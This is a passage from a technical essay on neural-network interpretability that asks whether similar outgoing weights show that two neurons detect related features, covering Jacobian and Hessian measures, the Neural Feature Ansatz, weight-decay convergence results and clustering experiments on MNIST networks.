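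The simplest option is to compare the columns of the product AW. This handles both counterexamples correctly, giving cosines of 1 and −1. But it leaves out the gates, so it gives the pair (1, 3) and (1, −3) a score of −0.8 even if the second target never becomes active. The same simplification hid the connections of the boundary detectors in InceptionV1.

Multiplying absolute weights is an older idea, which Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) adapted in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* from an algorithm that Garson published in 1991. To find inputs that affect the output jointly rather than separately, they needed to measure how much each hidden neuron matters. They multiplied the absolute values of all the weight matrices between the neuron and the output, which adds up the strengths of all the paths. They proved that the result is an upper limit on the size of the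 output's derivative with respect to the neuron if no activation function has a slope of more than 1. For ReLU, the limit holds because a gate can only remove a path, and paths of opposite signs can only cancel.

The absolute product can therefore rule out a large effect, but it is a poor way to compare two neurons. In the second counterexample, it is 1.01 for both neurons, although their true effects are 1.01 and −0.99. It can also be positive for a neuron that has no effect on the output, which happens when the neuron excites two units equally, both units are active, and the output subtracts one from the other.

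Averaging JᵀJ over inputs accounts for both signs and gates, and it requires inputs but no labels. The amount of computation depends on the number of outputs, because backpropagation, the usual method for computing derivatives, produces one row of J at a time. A digit classifier needs ten passes per input, while a language model would need tens of thousands, one per logit. Random sampling reduces the number of passes. Let v be a random vector with one entry per output, where the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A single pass gives Jᵀv, and the average of (Jᵀv)(Jᵀv)ᵀ over many draws of v approaches JᵀJ.

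The fourth method uses the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. Its entry for neurons i and j shows how a change in neuron j's activity changes neuron i's effect on the loss. Lange and colleagues use this as one of their downstream measures, alongside the averaged Jacobian. In general, computing the Hessian requires both the outputs and the correct answers, because the loss compares them. In a ReLU network, however, J stays constant under small changes in h, and the Hessian reduces to JᵀHJ, where H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For squared error, H is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the measure is the same as the averaged Jacobian up to scale. For a softmax classifier trained to maximise the log probability of the correct class, H is diag(p) − ppᵀ. H doesn't depend on the correct answer in either of these common cases, so the measure doesn't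 require labels.

The softmax version gives uncertain predictions the most influence. With two classes, H is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. If two inputs have the same Jacobian, one with a probability of 0.99 therefore counts about one twenty-fifth as much as one with a probability of 0.5.

### The Neural Feature Ansatz

Computing an averaged Jacobian requires running the network on many inputs, which comparing weights was meant to avoid. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed a conjecture, the Neural Feature Ansatz, to explain how networks learn which features to use. If it holds, those runs are unnecessary, at least after training.

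The conjecture concerns the average gradient outer product, G. For a network with one output f, take the gradient ∇f with respect to the activities that a layer reads, and average over the data:

G = E[∇f ∇fᵀ]

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, give the definition for several outputs, which is E[JᵀJ]. So G is the matrix WᵀQW from above. The ansatz is that in a trained network

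WᵀW ∝ Gˢ

for some positive power s. Raising G to the power s keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used s = 1 in 2022, and later work allows other powers.

In the ansatz, W is the weight matrix a layer applies to its input. If that input is a hidden layer, the columns of W are the outgoing vectors of its neurons, and WᵀW is their Gram matrix. If the ansatz held exactly, we could calculate every downstream cosine from the outgoing weights alone.

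With s = 1, the downstream cosine would equal the outgoing similarity. Other powers change the scores. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose outgoing vectors each have a squared norm of 2 and have a dot product of 1, so their outgoing similarity is 0.5. If s = 1/2, G is proportional to the square of the Gram matrix, whose entries are 5 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere, so the downstream cosine is 0.8. If s = 1/3, it is 0.93.

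Raising the Gram matrix to a power other than 1 also makes each pair's downstream cosine depend on the layer's other neurons. With the outgoing vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the first two neurons have an outgoing cosine of 0. Squaring the Gram matrix gives them a downstream cosine of 0.5, because both are similar to the third. So we would need the correct power and the whole Gram matrix to calculate a pair's downstream cosine.

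### Evidence from trained networks

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the ansatz on ReLU networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on 121 classification tasks with tabular data. They compared the entries of WᵀW and G for the first five weight matrices and found a median correlation above 0.85. Four of these matrices contain the outgoing weights of hidden neurons, so this evidence is directly relevant to outgoing similarity. The sixth matrix connects the last hidden layer to the output, where WᵀW and G are equal anyway.

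The paper's highest correlations, at least 0.97 for four tasks on photographs of faces, are less relevant because they are for the first weight matrix, whose columns belong to pixels rather than neurons. In a smaller face classifier with 64 neurons per layer, the correlation was 0.99 for the first matrix and above 0.78 for the four matrices between hidden layers. Mallinar and colleagues also report high correlations in networks trained on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime.

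For the tabular tasks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues subtracted each layer's initial weights before calculating WᵀW, so their result is about how the weights changed during training. The outgoing vectors of a trained network also contain the initial weights, which can add a lot of random similarity or dissimilarity if training did not change them much.

A correlation over all entries can also be high without much agreement about individual pairs. Two unrelated tables of cosines, each for 1,024 neurons with random weights to 1,024 targets, have a correlation of about 0.5 just because both have 1s on the diagonal. The correlations for the networks in the study were much higher, and G consistently predicted the trained weights better than the Gram matrix of the initial weights did. Still, a correlation calculated without the diagonal would be more informative for comparing neurons.

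Other tests are less favourable. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) compared G with WᵀW at each hidden layer of ReLU networks that classify digits and small photographs. At the end of training, WᵀW generally correlated less closely with G than with another formula, which they derived from the conditions that hold when training with a penalty on large weights has converged.

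*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) tests whether G and the weights concentrate on the directions relevant to the task. In its ReLU networks, these directions held 83% to 90% of the sum of G's eigenvalues but only 29% to 50% of the squared weight. With s = 1, the two shares would be equal. A power below 1 would spread the weights more evenly than G and so might fit the result, but the paper did not test one.

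### Proof for linear networks

The ansatz has a clean proof for networks without nonlinear functions. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, consider L weight matrices in a row, with training in infinitely small steps. They call adjacent matrices balanced if

W_l W_lᵀ = W_{l+1}ᵀ W_{l+1}

If a linear network starts out balanced, this kind of training keeps it balanced. With two matrices, the Jacobian is W₂W₁ for every input, and replacing W₂ᵀW₂ with W₁W₁ᵀ gives

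G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

With L matrices, repeating the same replacement from the output backwards gives G = (W₁ᵀW₁)ᴸ, so the ansatz holds with s = 1/L. If the network starts out unbalanced, a penalty on squared weights shrinks the imbalance exponentially, and the ansatz becomes accurate as training continues.

The theorem is about the first matrix, which multiplies the inputs, but the same steps work from any later layer, with a power of one over the number of weight matrices remaining. In a balanced linear network with three matrices, s is 1/2 for the outgoing weights of the first hidden layer and 1 for those of the second, so no single power is correct for both layers.

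Tansley and colleagues checked this in networks with several linear layers and one ReLU layer at the end, measuring only the linear part. In a run with five linear layers and an unbalanced start, the cosine between the first layer's Gram matrix and the fifth root of G rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 afterwards. The cosine was already high before training, which is another reason to be cautious about a high score for the whole matrix. The result may not apply to fully nonlinear networks, because their gates change with the input.

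### Counterexamples in nonlinear networks

The gates alone make the ansatz fail in a very small network. Tansley and colleagues consider the function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with x₁ and x₂ spread evenly between −1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons compute it exactly, with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so WᵀW is the identity matrix. Each derivative is 1 on half of the inputs, and both are 1 on a quarter of them, so G has 1/2 on its diagonal and 1/4 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4. These remain different when raised to any positive power, so no positive power of G is proportional to the identity matrix.

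This is the first counterexample from above with gates that are sometimes closed. The weights from x₁ and x₂ have a cosine of 0, but their downstream cosine is 0.5. x₁ and x₂ are inputs here, but the same can happen between hidden layers. If two ReLU neurons have activities spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, giving each target a bias of −0.5 produces the same gates and the same two cosines.

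Adding a third neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of 0 does not change the function or G. But WᵀW now has 2s on its diagonal and 1s elsewhere, and the ansatz holds with s = 1. So whether the ansatz holds depends on more than the function the network computes. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) makes the related point that G at the inputs can be the same for networks with quite different hidden weights. The ansatz holds only if training reaches the right weights, and a penalty on squared weights would shrink the third neuron's incoming weights until the ansatz failed again.

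Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a case that fails much more badly after ordinary training. Their network has one hidden layer of neurons that square their pre-activations, and it learns 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Almost every training input is (1, 1, 0, 0), where the output depends weakly on x₁ and x₂ and not at all on x₃ or x₄. G averages over the data, so it consists almost entirely of these weak effects. The weights must also fit the rare inputs on which x₃x₄ matters, and most of the weight goes to x₃ and x₄ because that term has a much larger coefficient. After training, the cosine between G and WᵀW was below 0.07. They also prove that, for any fixed power s, some choice of data and weight penalty makes this cosine arbitrarily close to zero.

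That network shows a difference between the two kinds of comparison that remains whatever power is chosen. Outgoing weights reflect what a neuron can do on any input, including rare ones, while an averaged Jacobian reflects what it does on typical inputs. Someone studying a failure that occurs once in 100,000 inputs might therefore prefer the weights, or calculate the Jacobian only on inputs where the failure occurs.

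Nyström replaces the ansatz with a weaker condition, that WᵀW and G have the same eigenvectors. He concludes that whether even this holds depends on the layer, and that training does not generally produce it. In his experiments, the mismatch was smaller in wider networks. It was also small at the interior layers of deeper networks, partly because large opposing terms cancelled. Even where the weaker condition holds, it is not enough for comparing pairs of neurons. In the two-neuron ReLU network, WᵀW is the identity matrix, which shares its eigenvectors with every symmetric matrix. The network therefore meets the condition, even though the cosine between its neurons is 0 when computed from their weights and 0.5 when computed from their effects on the output.

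## How training links outgoing weights to what a neuron detects

Similar outgoing weights are evidence that two neurons detect related features only if training connects neurons that detect related features to the same targets. Gradient descent gives some reason to expect this, because each update to a neuron's outgoing weights depends on when that neuron is active.

### What one training step does

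For a given input, let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the next layer's pre-activations z. This error signal has one entry per target unit, and a negative entry means that raising the unit would lower the loss. Since z contains the term h_i w_i, a small change in w_i changes z by h_i times as much. The gradient with respect to w_i is therefore δh_i, a step that Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, use in their proofs for networks of any depth. Averaging over inputs and writing η for the learning rate, one step of gradient descent changes the outgoing vector by

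Δw_i = −η E[δ h_i]

Two neurons with the same activities therefore receive the same update, even if they compute those activities from different incoming weights.

Neurons with different activities can also receive the same update. Suppose a softmax classifier is trained on equal numbers of cat, dog and car images, and always gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each. If training maximises the log probability of the correct class, δ is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Every cat image then has the error signal (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05). Suppose half the cats face left and half face right. In the last hidden layer, one neuron has an activity of 1 on left-facing cats, another has an activity of 1 on right-facing cats, and both have an activity of 0 on all other images. Each neuron is therefore active on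 a sixth of the images. Their activities have a correlation of −0.2, but both outgoing vectors change by η(0.1, −0.05, −0.05)/6.

The dot product of two updates shows when this happens in general. If x and x′ are two inputs drawn independently from the training data, then

Δw_i · Δw_j = η² E[h_i(x) h_j(x′) δ(x) · δ(x′)]

The updates to two neurons' outgoing weights point in similar directions when the neurons fire on inputs with similar error signals. Training therefore tends to connect neurons to the same targets if the features they detect require the same correction. This applies to left- and right-facing cats, and also to cats and sofas if most of the sofas in the training data have cats on them.

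### The condition at the end of training

A trained outgoing vector is the sum of its initial value and all its updates, so it partly reflects errors that the network stopped making long ago. Weight decay gradually removes this history. In its plain form, called L2 weight decay, it adds λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of this total is zero. There, λw_i + E[δh_i] = 0, and so

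w_i = −E[δ h_i] / λ

In the classifier, this makes the weight from neuron i to class k equal to (E[y_k h_i] − E[p_k h_i]) / λ, where y_k is 1 for inputs in class k and 0 for others, and p_k is the predicted probability of class k. The weight is positive if the neuron's activity goes with the class k label more strongly than with the predicted probability of class k. The labels and the probabilities each add up to 1 over the classes, so the entries of w_i add up to 0, which means weight decay has already centred the outgoing vectors.

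The formula is linear in h_i. If neuron j is always c times as active as neuron i, its outgoing vector is c times as long and, for a positive c, points the same way. Neurons with equal activities have equal outgoing vectors. For neurons with similar activities, subtracting the two formulas gives a limit on how far the vectors can differ:

‖w_i − w_j‖ ≤ E[‖δ‖ |h_i − h_j|] / λ

Neurons with the same outgoing weights can have different activities. The formula reduces a neuron's activities on 60,000 training images to one number per target unit, which is ten numbers for a digit classifier. Many different sets of activities give the same ten numbers. The two cat neurons are one example, and ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) in a network trained to output |x| are another.

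A low outgoing similarity is therefore evidence that two neurons are not duplicates, but a high similarity does not show that they are. If two neurons have nearly the same activities but a low outgoing similarity, the small difference between their activities probably affects what the network computes. For example, two neurons with outgoing vectors u + v and u − v contribute (h_i + h_j)u + (h_i − h_j)v to the next layer, so a long v makes the next layer sensitive to the difference h_i − h_j.

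### When the condition is a poor guide

The limit on ‖w_i − w_j‖ can be too loose to be useful when λ is small. With λ = 0.0001, an average error signal of length 0.01 and activities that always differ by 0.1, the two vectors could differ by as much as 10. The limit is loosest for networks that cannot fit their data exactly, such as language models, since the next token is often unpredictable. Their errors stay large on individual inputs but mostly cancel in E[δh_i]. The limit adds up the sizes of the errors, so it does not account for this cancellation.

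Training may also stop before two duplicate neurons have similar outgoing vectors. While the neurons have equal activities, their outgoing weights receive the same gradient, so only weight decay brings the vectors together. Each step multiplies the difference w_i − w_j by 1 − ηλ. With learning rate η = 0.1 and weight decay λ = 0.0001, halving the difference takes about 69,000 steps. Without weight decay, the difference never shrinks, so two duplicates may have a low similarity score because of their random initial weights.

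The formula for w_i fails under AdamW, an optimiser widely used to train language models, because AdamW divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size and applies weight decay separately. Exact duplicates still end up with equal outgoing vectors, because their gradients are the same at every step. If one neuron is always c times as active as another, the division cancels c (apart from a small constant in the denominator), and the two vectors converge to the same length and direction. Their cosine is 1 either way. But the limit for neurons that are merely similar no longer holds.

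### Two kinds of redundancy

Weight decay also settles outgoing weights that the loss alone leaves undetermined. Bushnaq and colleagues trace this freedom to two sources. Both arise because the derivative of an output with respect to a single weight is the product of an activity and a derivative further downstream.

The first source is linear dependence between activities, as with duplicate neurons. Suppose neuron 3's activity is always the sum of the activities of neurons 1 and 2. We can then add any vector u to w₁ and w₂ and subtract it from w₃ without changing z. Each such dependence lets the outgoing weights vary in as many directions as there are target units. Weight decay removes this freedom at a stationary point, where the formula gives w₃ = w₁ + w₂.

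The second source is linear dependence between the gradients that come back from later layers. If the output depends only on the sum of two target units, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect. Two neurons that both have the outgoing vector (1, 1) could instead have (4, −2) and (−2, 4), which would lower their cosine from 1 to −0.8 without changing the output. Each such dependence affects every neuron in the layer, however different their activities are. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that in nonlinear networks this freedom may hold only for small changes to the weights.

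Weight decay also removes the second kind of freedom. Every w_i is a weighted sum of error signals, so it lies in the space they span. In the example, both entries of every outgoing vector become equal, which makes every cosine 1 or −1. Restricting the vectors to this space also raises the scores expected by chance. If a layer has 768 targets but the error signals span only ten dimensions, the trained outgoing vectors lie in the same ten dimensions. Cosines between random vectors in ten dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.036 in 768 dimensions. Shuffling the weights would not reproduce this increase, because the shuffled vectors would spread over all 768 dimensions.

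Bushnaq and colleagues expect dependences to be only approximate in practice. They also call two ReLU neurons synchronized when both are active on exactly the same training inputs, and they describe such pairs as a third source of freedom.

### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Taking the dot product of w_i with the formula for w_j gives an expression for each entry of the Gram matrix:

w_i · w_j = −E[(w_i · δ) h_j] / λ

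The quantity w_i · δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to neuron i's activity. The outgoing vectors of neurons i and j therefore have a large positive dot product if neuron j tends to fire on inputs where more activity from neuron i would lower the loss, whether or not neuron i fires on those inputs. In the classifier, for example, more activity from the left-facing cat neuron would lower the loss on images of right-facing cats, where the other neuron fires.

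Boix-Adsera and colleagues call the matrix form of this equation the Features at Convergence Theorem:

WᵀW = −E[(∇_h ℓ) hᵀ] / λ

Here ∇_h ℓ is the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the hidden activities. The theorem holds for any weight matrix W that multiplies activities, in any network, if λ > 0 and the gradient with respect to W is zero.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues proposed the theorem as an alternative to the Neural Feature Ansatz. Unlike the ansatz, it has no exponent to choose. The theorem's two sides had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 in linear networks of several depths, and 0.994 in a network built to make the ansatz fail. The theorem also helps explain why the ansatz often works. The researchers used each formula in turn to update the features of a kernel method, which predicts from similarities between data points. Average accuracy over 120 tabular datasets was 85.2%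 with the theorem, 85.1% with the ansatz and 83.7% without feature learning.

In trained networks, however, a close match between the two sides of the equation is weaker evidence about features than it may seem, because the equation holds at every stationary point. Comparing the two sides tests whether training has reached such a point. In ReLU networks trained on small photographs, the correlation stayed low for most of training and rose sharply to nearly 1 near the end. This comparison is useful before interpreting a low outgoing similarity, because if the two sides disagree, the argument that duplicates must have similar outgoing vectors does not yet apply.

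### When the weights match the activities

A stronger relation would make outgoing similarity a direct substitute for activation similarity. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose that training drives a fully connected layer towards

WᵀW ∝ E[hhᵀ] ∝ E[∇_h ℓ (∇_h ℓ)ᵀ]

along with three matching relations for the layer's output. If the first proportion held exactly, the cosine between two outgoing vectors would equal the cosine between the neurons' activities over the training data. Ziyin and colleagues call all six relations together the Canonical Representation Hypothesis. The idea behind their proof is that noise in the gradients expands the weights and activities in some directions while weight decay shrinks them, and the two effects must balance by the end of training.

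The proof assumes that the activities have about the same total size on every input, and that the error signals do too. It also requires both W and WᵀW to stay constant on average. If the updates ΔW average to zero, WᵀW still grows by E[ΔWᵀΔW] per step, so both conditions hold exactly only when every update is zero. Training on small random batches does not normally reach that state. Ziyin and colleagues give this conflict between the two conditions as a primary reason for the hypothesis to fail.

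In their experiments, all six relations reached correlations above 0.7 early in training in the last fully connected layers of an image classifier, then improved further. Stronger weight decay always improved the match in fully connected networks, and later layers matched better than earlier ones. With weak weight decay, their theory predicts that WᵀW will still match the gradients well but will match the activities poorly, so outgoing similarity will reflect how neurons affect the loss rather than when they fire. Their transformer experiment compared activities with gradients at the outputs of attention heads, so it does not test the outgoing weights of MLP neurons.

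The good match in the last layers may also have a drawback for interpretation. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, for a classifier that fits its training data perfectly and meets a further condition on the errors, the hypothesis is equivalent to neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer responds in the same way to every input in a class. A collapsed layer has no neuron that responds only to left-facing cats, because every neuron responds equally to all cats. Outgoing and activation similarity agree in such a layer because it has lost the distinctions on which they could disagree.

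### Balanced weights in linear networks

Training also links a neuron's outgoing weights to its incoming weights. Take a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, so that z = W₂W₁x. Row i of W₁ is the incoming vector v_i, and column i of W₂ is the outgoing vector w_i. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If M = E[δxᵀ], it changes the weights at the rates

dW₂/dt = −MW₁ᵀ and dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀM

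The product rule then gives

d(W₂ᵀW₂)/dt = −W₁MᵀW₂ − W₂ᵀMW₁ᵀ = d(W₁W₁ᵀ)/dt

The difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ therefore never changes. If it starts at zero, which is called a balanced start, then w_i · w_j = v_i · v_j throughout training, so each pair of neurons has the same cosine between its outgoing vectors as between its incoming vectors. Du and colleagues show that the difference stays constant for any two consecutive layers with no nonlinear function between them, even if the rest of the network is nonlinear.

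The weights don't have to start exactly balanced. If the initial weights are small, the fixed difference is small compared with the trained weights. With weight decay, the difference shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), according to a result that Tansley and colleagues use.

Even when two neurons' incoming and outgoing weights have the same cosine, their activities can have a different one. Suppose W₁ and W₂ are both the identity matrix, so the network is balanced and copies its two inputs. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, so do the two hidden neurons, although their outgoing similarity is 0. The cosines for activities and weights match for every pair of neurons only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance and a mean of zero.

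### What changes with ReLU neurons

For a ReLU neuron with gate d_i (1 or 0, as before), the incoming weights learn only from inputs on which the gate is open, so that dv_i/dt = −E[(w_i · δ) d_i x]. Repeating the calculation for a pair of neurons gives

d(w_i · w_j − v_i · v_j)/dt = E[(d_i − d_j) ((w_i · δ)(v_j · x) − (w_j · δ)(v_i · x))]

When i = j, the right-hand side is zero, so ‖w_i‖² − ‖v_i‖² stays constant for each neuron. Du and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks of any depth. For two different neurons, any input that activates only one of them can change the corresponding difference. Training therefore links the lengths of a neuron's incoming and outgoing vectors but does not constrain the angles between neurons.

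No other conservation law fills this gap, at least for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) proves that such a ReLU network has exactly one independent conserved quantity per hidden neuron, counting only quantities that gradient flow conserves for every dataset. A ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons therefore has 100 such quantities, while a linear network of the same size can have 5,050.

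Du and colleagues checked the weaker result in a ReLU network with three weight matrices. They started with small weights and about the same sum of squared weights in each matrix. After 10,000 steps, the sums had grown to 42.9, 43.8 and 43.7. The balance is only approximate because real training steps are not infinitely small. They left adaptive optimisers, which include AdamW, to future work.

If two ReLU neurons are synchronized, then d_i = d_j on every training input, so the right-hand side of the equation for pairs is zero. As long as they stay synchronized, w_i · w_j − v_i · v_j is constant, as in a linear network.

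Weight decay makes this a partial converse to the earlier result. At a stationary point, the incoming weights satisfy

v_i = −E[(w_i · δ) d_i x] / λ

with the bias included as an extra incoming weight under the same penalty. If two neurons have equal outgoing vectors and are synchronized, the right-hand side is the same for both, so their incoming weights and activities are equal too. If one outgoing vector is a positive multiple of the other, their activities are proportional. The left- and right-facing cat neurons fail this test because they are active on different images. In a ReLU layer trained to convergence with weight decay, a high outgoing similarity is therefore much stronger evidence that two neurons are duplicates if they also switch on and off together. Checking this requires data, but only for the pairs that the weights have already picked out.

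## Experiments that compare or cluster neurons

Training theory predicts that near-duplicate neurons will have similar outgoing weights, at least under weight decay. It also allows neurons with similar outgoing weights to detect quite different things, and only experiments can show how often they do. In the most direct experiment, Lange and colleagues grouped the same neurons twice, first by what activates them and then by their downstream effects, and checked whether the groups matched.

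### Grouping the same neurons in two ways

Lange and colleagues trained over 300 fully connected networks on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Most had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, while others had two layers of 256 or five layers of 64. All had ten outputs, one logit for each digit. The networks differed in regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Some had L2 weight decay of varying strength, some had an L1 penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, and some had dropout, which sets randomly chosen activities to zero during training. The researchers discarded any network with a test accuracy below 80%.

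For each hidden layer, they calculated two upstream measures (the absolute covariance of the neurons' activities and the similarity of their derivatives with respect to the pixels) and two downstream measures (the averaged Jacobian of the logits and the Hessian of the loss). Each measure had a raw and a normalised version, giving eight tables per layer. In the last hidden layer, the entries of the normalised Jacobian table are exactly the absolute cosines between the outgoing weight vectors, so for that layer the experiment directly compares outgoing similarity with activation similarity.

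They clustered each table by maximising modularity. They counted the clusters using the exponential of the entropy of the cluster sizes, which gives small clusters little influence. For example, two clusters of 32 neurons count as 2, while clusters of 60 and 4 count as 1.3. By this count, a layer of 64 neurons usually had between two and six clusters, and training made little difference to the number.

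Lange and colleagues compared two groupings of the same layer using an index between 0 and 1, which is high when a neuron's cluster in one grouping predicts its cluster in the other well. A reviewer pointed out that this index could exaggerate disagreement, because one table may have several equally good groupings. For example, if six neurons form a ring in which each is similar only to its two neighbours, there are three ways to cut the ring into two groups of three, each with a modularity of 0.17.

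The researchers therefore added a transfer test. If P_A is the best grouping for table A and P_B is the best grouping for table B, the transfer score is

(Q(A, P_B) + Q(B, P_A)) / 2

For two different cuts of the same ring, this score is still 0.17, so the test does not count them as a disagreement. The result is different if table A links neuron 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, while table B links 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Each table's own best grouping scores 0.5, but the transfer score is −0.5 because each grouping separates every pair that the other table links.

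Upstream measures usually agreed with each other about the clusters, and so did downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the two kinds. Lange and colleagues had expected the measures to be broadly consistent. The wider and deeper networks gave the same result, and the transfer test confirmed the overall pattern.

There were some exceptions. With weak regularisation, even the upstream measures produced clusters that differed from each other. With a strong L1 penalty, upstream and downstream clusters agreed moderately well, but only when the downstream measures were not normalised. The cosine is normalised, so this exception does not apply to it.

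### What was already there before training

The researchers repeated the analysis on 100 untrained networks of each shape. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in these networks, while the upstream measures came to agree only through training. At least for the last hidden layer, there is a simpler explanation for the downstream agreement than that networks have downstream modules before training.

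The Hessian there is Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where p contains the predicted probabilities. An untrained network gives each of the ten digits a probability of roughly 0.1. The entry for neurons i and j is then approximately

0.1 × (w_i · w_j − S_i S_j / 10)

where S_i is the sum of neuron i's outgoing weights. This is one tenth of the dot product of the two centred outgoing vectors. After normalisation, the Jacobian measure is the absolute cosine of the outgoing vectors and the Hessian measure is close to their absolute Pearson correlation. These two numbers are usually similar for random weights, so the downstream measures largely agree because of how they are defined.

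The agreement between upstream and downstream clusters is more informative. In the last hidden layer of an untrained network, the outgoing weights are random and unrelated to what the neurons detect, so any agreement is due to chance. Lange and colleagues found that training tended to increase the agreement, but only weakly. This is some evidence that training links a neuron's outgoing weights to what it detects, though the link in these networks was too weak to produce matching clusters.

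### How far the result applies to outgoing weights

The comparison of clusters averages over all hidden layers, but it includes outgoing similarity as a measure only in the last one. In earlier layers, the downstream measures also depend on later weights. These layers account for half of the comparisons in the networks with two hidden layers and four fifths in the networks with five. The overall disagreement could therefore be larger or smaller than the disagreement for outgoing weights alone.

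The clusters are also large, averaging more than ten neurons each if 64 neurons form at most six clusters. Two groupings can then differ a lot even if the most similar pairs are the same in both. Testing the prediction about near-duplicates would require comparing the tables pair by pair.

Upstream measures can also miss neurons that detect related features. Two such neurons, like the left- and right-facing dog-head detectors, may feed the same target without ever being active together. The disagreement Lange and colleagues found is therefore stronger evidence against using outgoing weights as a substitute for activation similarity than against using them to find related features.

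Digit classifiers are a difficult setting for outgoing similarity because, with ten outputs, about 240 of the 2,016 pairs of neurons in a 64-neuron layer would have a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 by chance. The researchers say it isn't obvious whether recognising digits has a meaningful modular solution, and they think the two kinds of clusters might match better in larger models with more structured tasks.

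### Dropout and near-copies

Lange and colleagues also measured how regularisation affects modularity. In the standard networks, dropout increased modularity more than either weight penalty did, especially for the upstream measures. They had expected dropout to reduce modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. The number of clusters hardly changed, so the score rose because the difference between within-cluster and between-cluster similarity grew. They concluded that dropout turns the members of a cluster into near-copies, perhaps so that the next layer still receives the information when one of them drops out. The effect was weaker in the wider networks. In the deeper ones, dropout increased upstream modularity most in the early layers and downstream modularity most in the later layers.

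Near-copies are interesting here because dropout should also make their outgoing weights alike. Suppose two neurons always have the same activity h, and the next layer needs their outgoing vectors to add up to u = w_i + w_j. Dropout removes each neuron half of the time and doubles its activity the rest of the time. The average contribution is still hu, but it now fluctuates, with a mean squared deviation of

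h² (‖w_i‖² + ‖w_j‖²)

For the three earlier ways of dividing the outgoing vector (1, 1) between duplicates, the mean squared deviation under dropout is h² if both neurons have (0.5, 0.5), 2h² if they have (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 10h² if they have (2, 2) and (−1, −1). Random fluctuations usually increase the loss, so dropout favours an equal split even without weight decay.

Copies that form in this way should cluster together whether neurons are grouped by their activities or by their outgoing weights. However, Lange and colleagues mention that upstream and downstream clusters agree more only under a strong L1 penalty, not under dropout. A possible reason is that neurons that are not copies also share outgoing directions, so a downstream cluster combines several groups of copies. Looking for upstream clusters inside the downstream ones would be an easy way to check this.

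### Grouping neurons by sources and targets together

Watanabe and colleagues used the connections in both directions at once. After reducing each weight to the presence or absence of a connection, they fitted a model in which every neuron in a layer belongs to one of several communities. The model has three sets of parameters:

- π_c is the share of neurons in community c.
- τ_ci is the probability that an incoming connection of a neuron in community c comes from unit i in the previous layer.
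- τ′_cj is the probability that an outgoing connection of such a neuron goes to unit j in the next layer.

The probability that a neuron belongs to community c is proportional to the product of π_c, τ_ci for each incoming connection, and τ′_cj for each outgoing connection. If the incoming connections favour community 1 over community 2 by 8 to 1, the outgoing connections favour community 2 by 2 to 1, and the communities are equally large, the neuron belongs to community 1 with probability 4/5. The final grouping does not show that the outgoing connections favoured community 2.

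The parameters and the memberships are both unknown, so the researchers estimated them with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. Each round calculates every neuron's membership probabilities from the current parameters, then updates the parameters from those probabilities. For example, the new τ′_cj is the share of community c's outgoing connections that go to unit j. The researchers ran 200 rounds from each of ten random starting points and kept the result with the highest expected log likelihood.

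The first experiment combined three unrelated tasks, each with 15 inputs and 15 outputs, and trained a single sigmoid network with 45 hidden neurons on all of them. An L1 penalty pushed unnecessary weights towards zero. The method then separated the network into three parts that matched the tasks. It still worked almost perfectly when the process that generated the data included up to seven links between the tasks, but it failed with eight or more.

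Here, outgoing connections are a good guide to what a neuron detects, because features of one task's inputs are useful only for that task's outputs. But the incoming connections contain the same information, so the experiment cannot show whether the outgoing ones would have been enough on their own. It also cannot show whether outgoing weights distinguish neurons that serve the same task, which is the harder problem in most networks.

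The second experiment tested whether networks with clearer communities make smaller errors on new data. For each pair of neurons in a layer, the researchers counted the units connected to both and calculated modularity from these counts. For hidden neurons, the count adds shared sources and shared targets. Across 300 networks trained on three independent tasks, the correlation between modularity and error ranged from −0.43 to −0.61 at one connection threshold, depending on the strength of the L1 penalty. The correlation was 0.04 with a higher threshold and the strongest penalty, and it also disappeared when the inputs of the three tasks depended strongly on each other.

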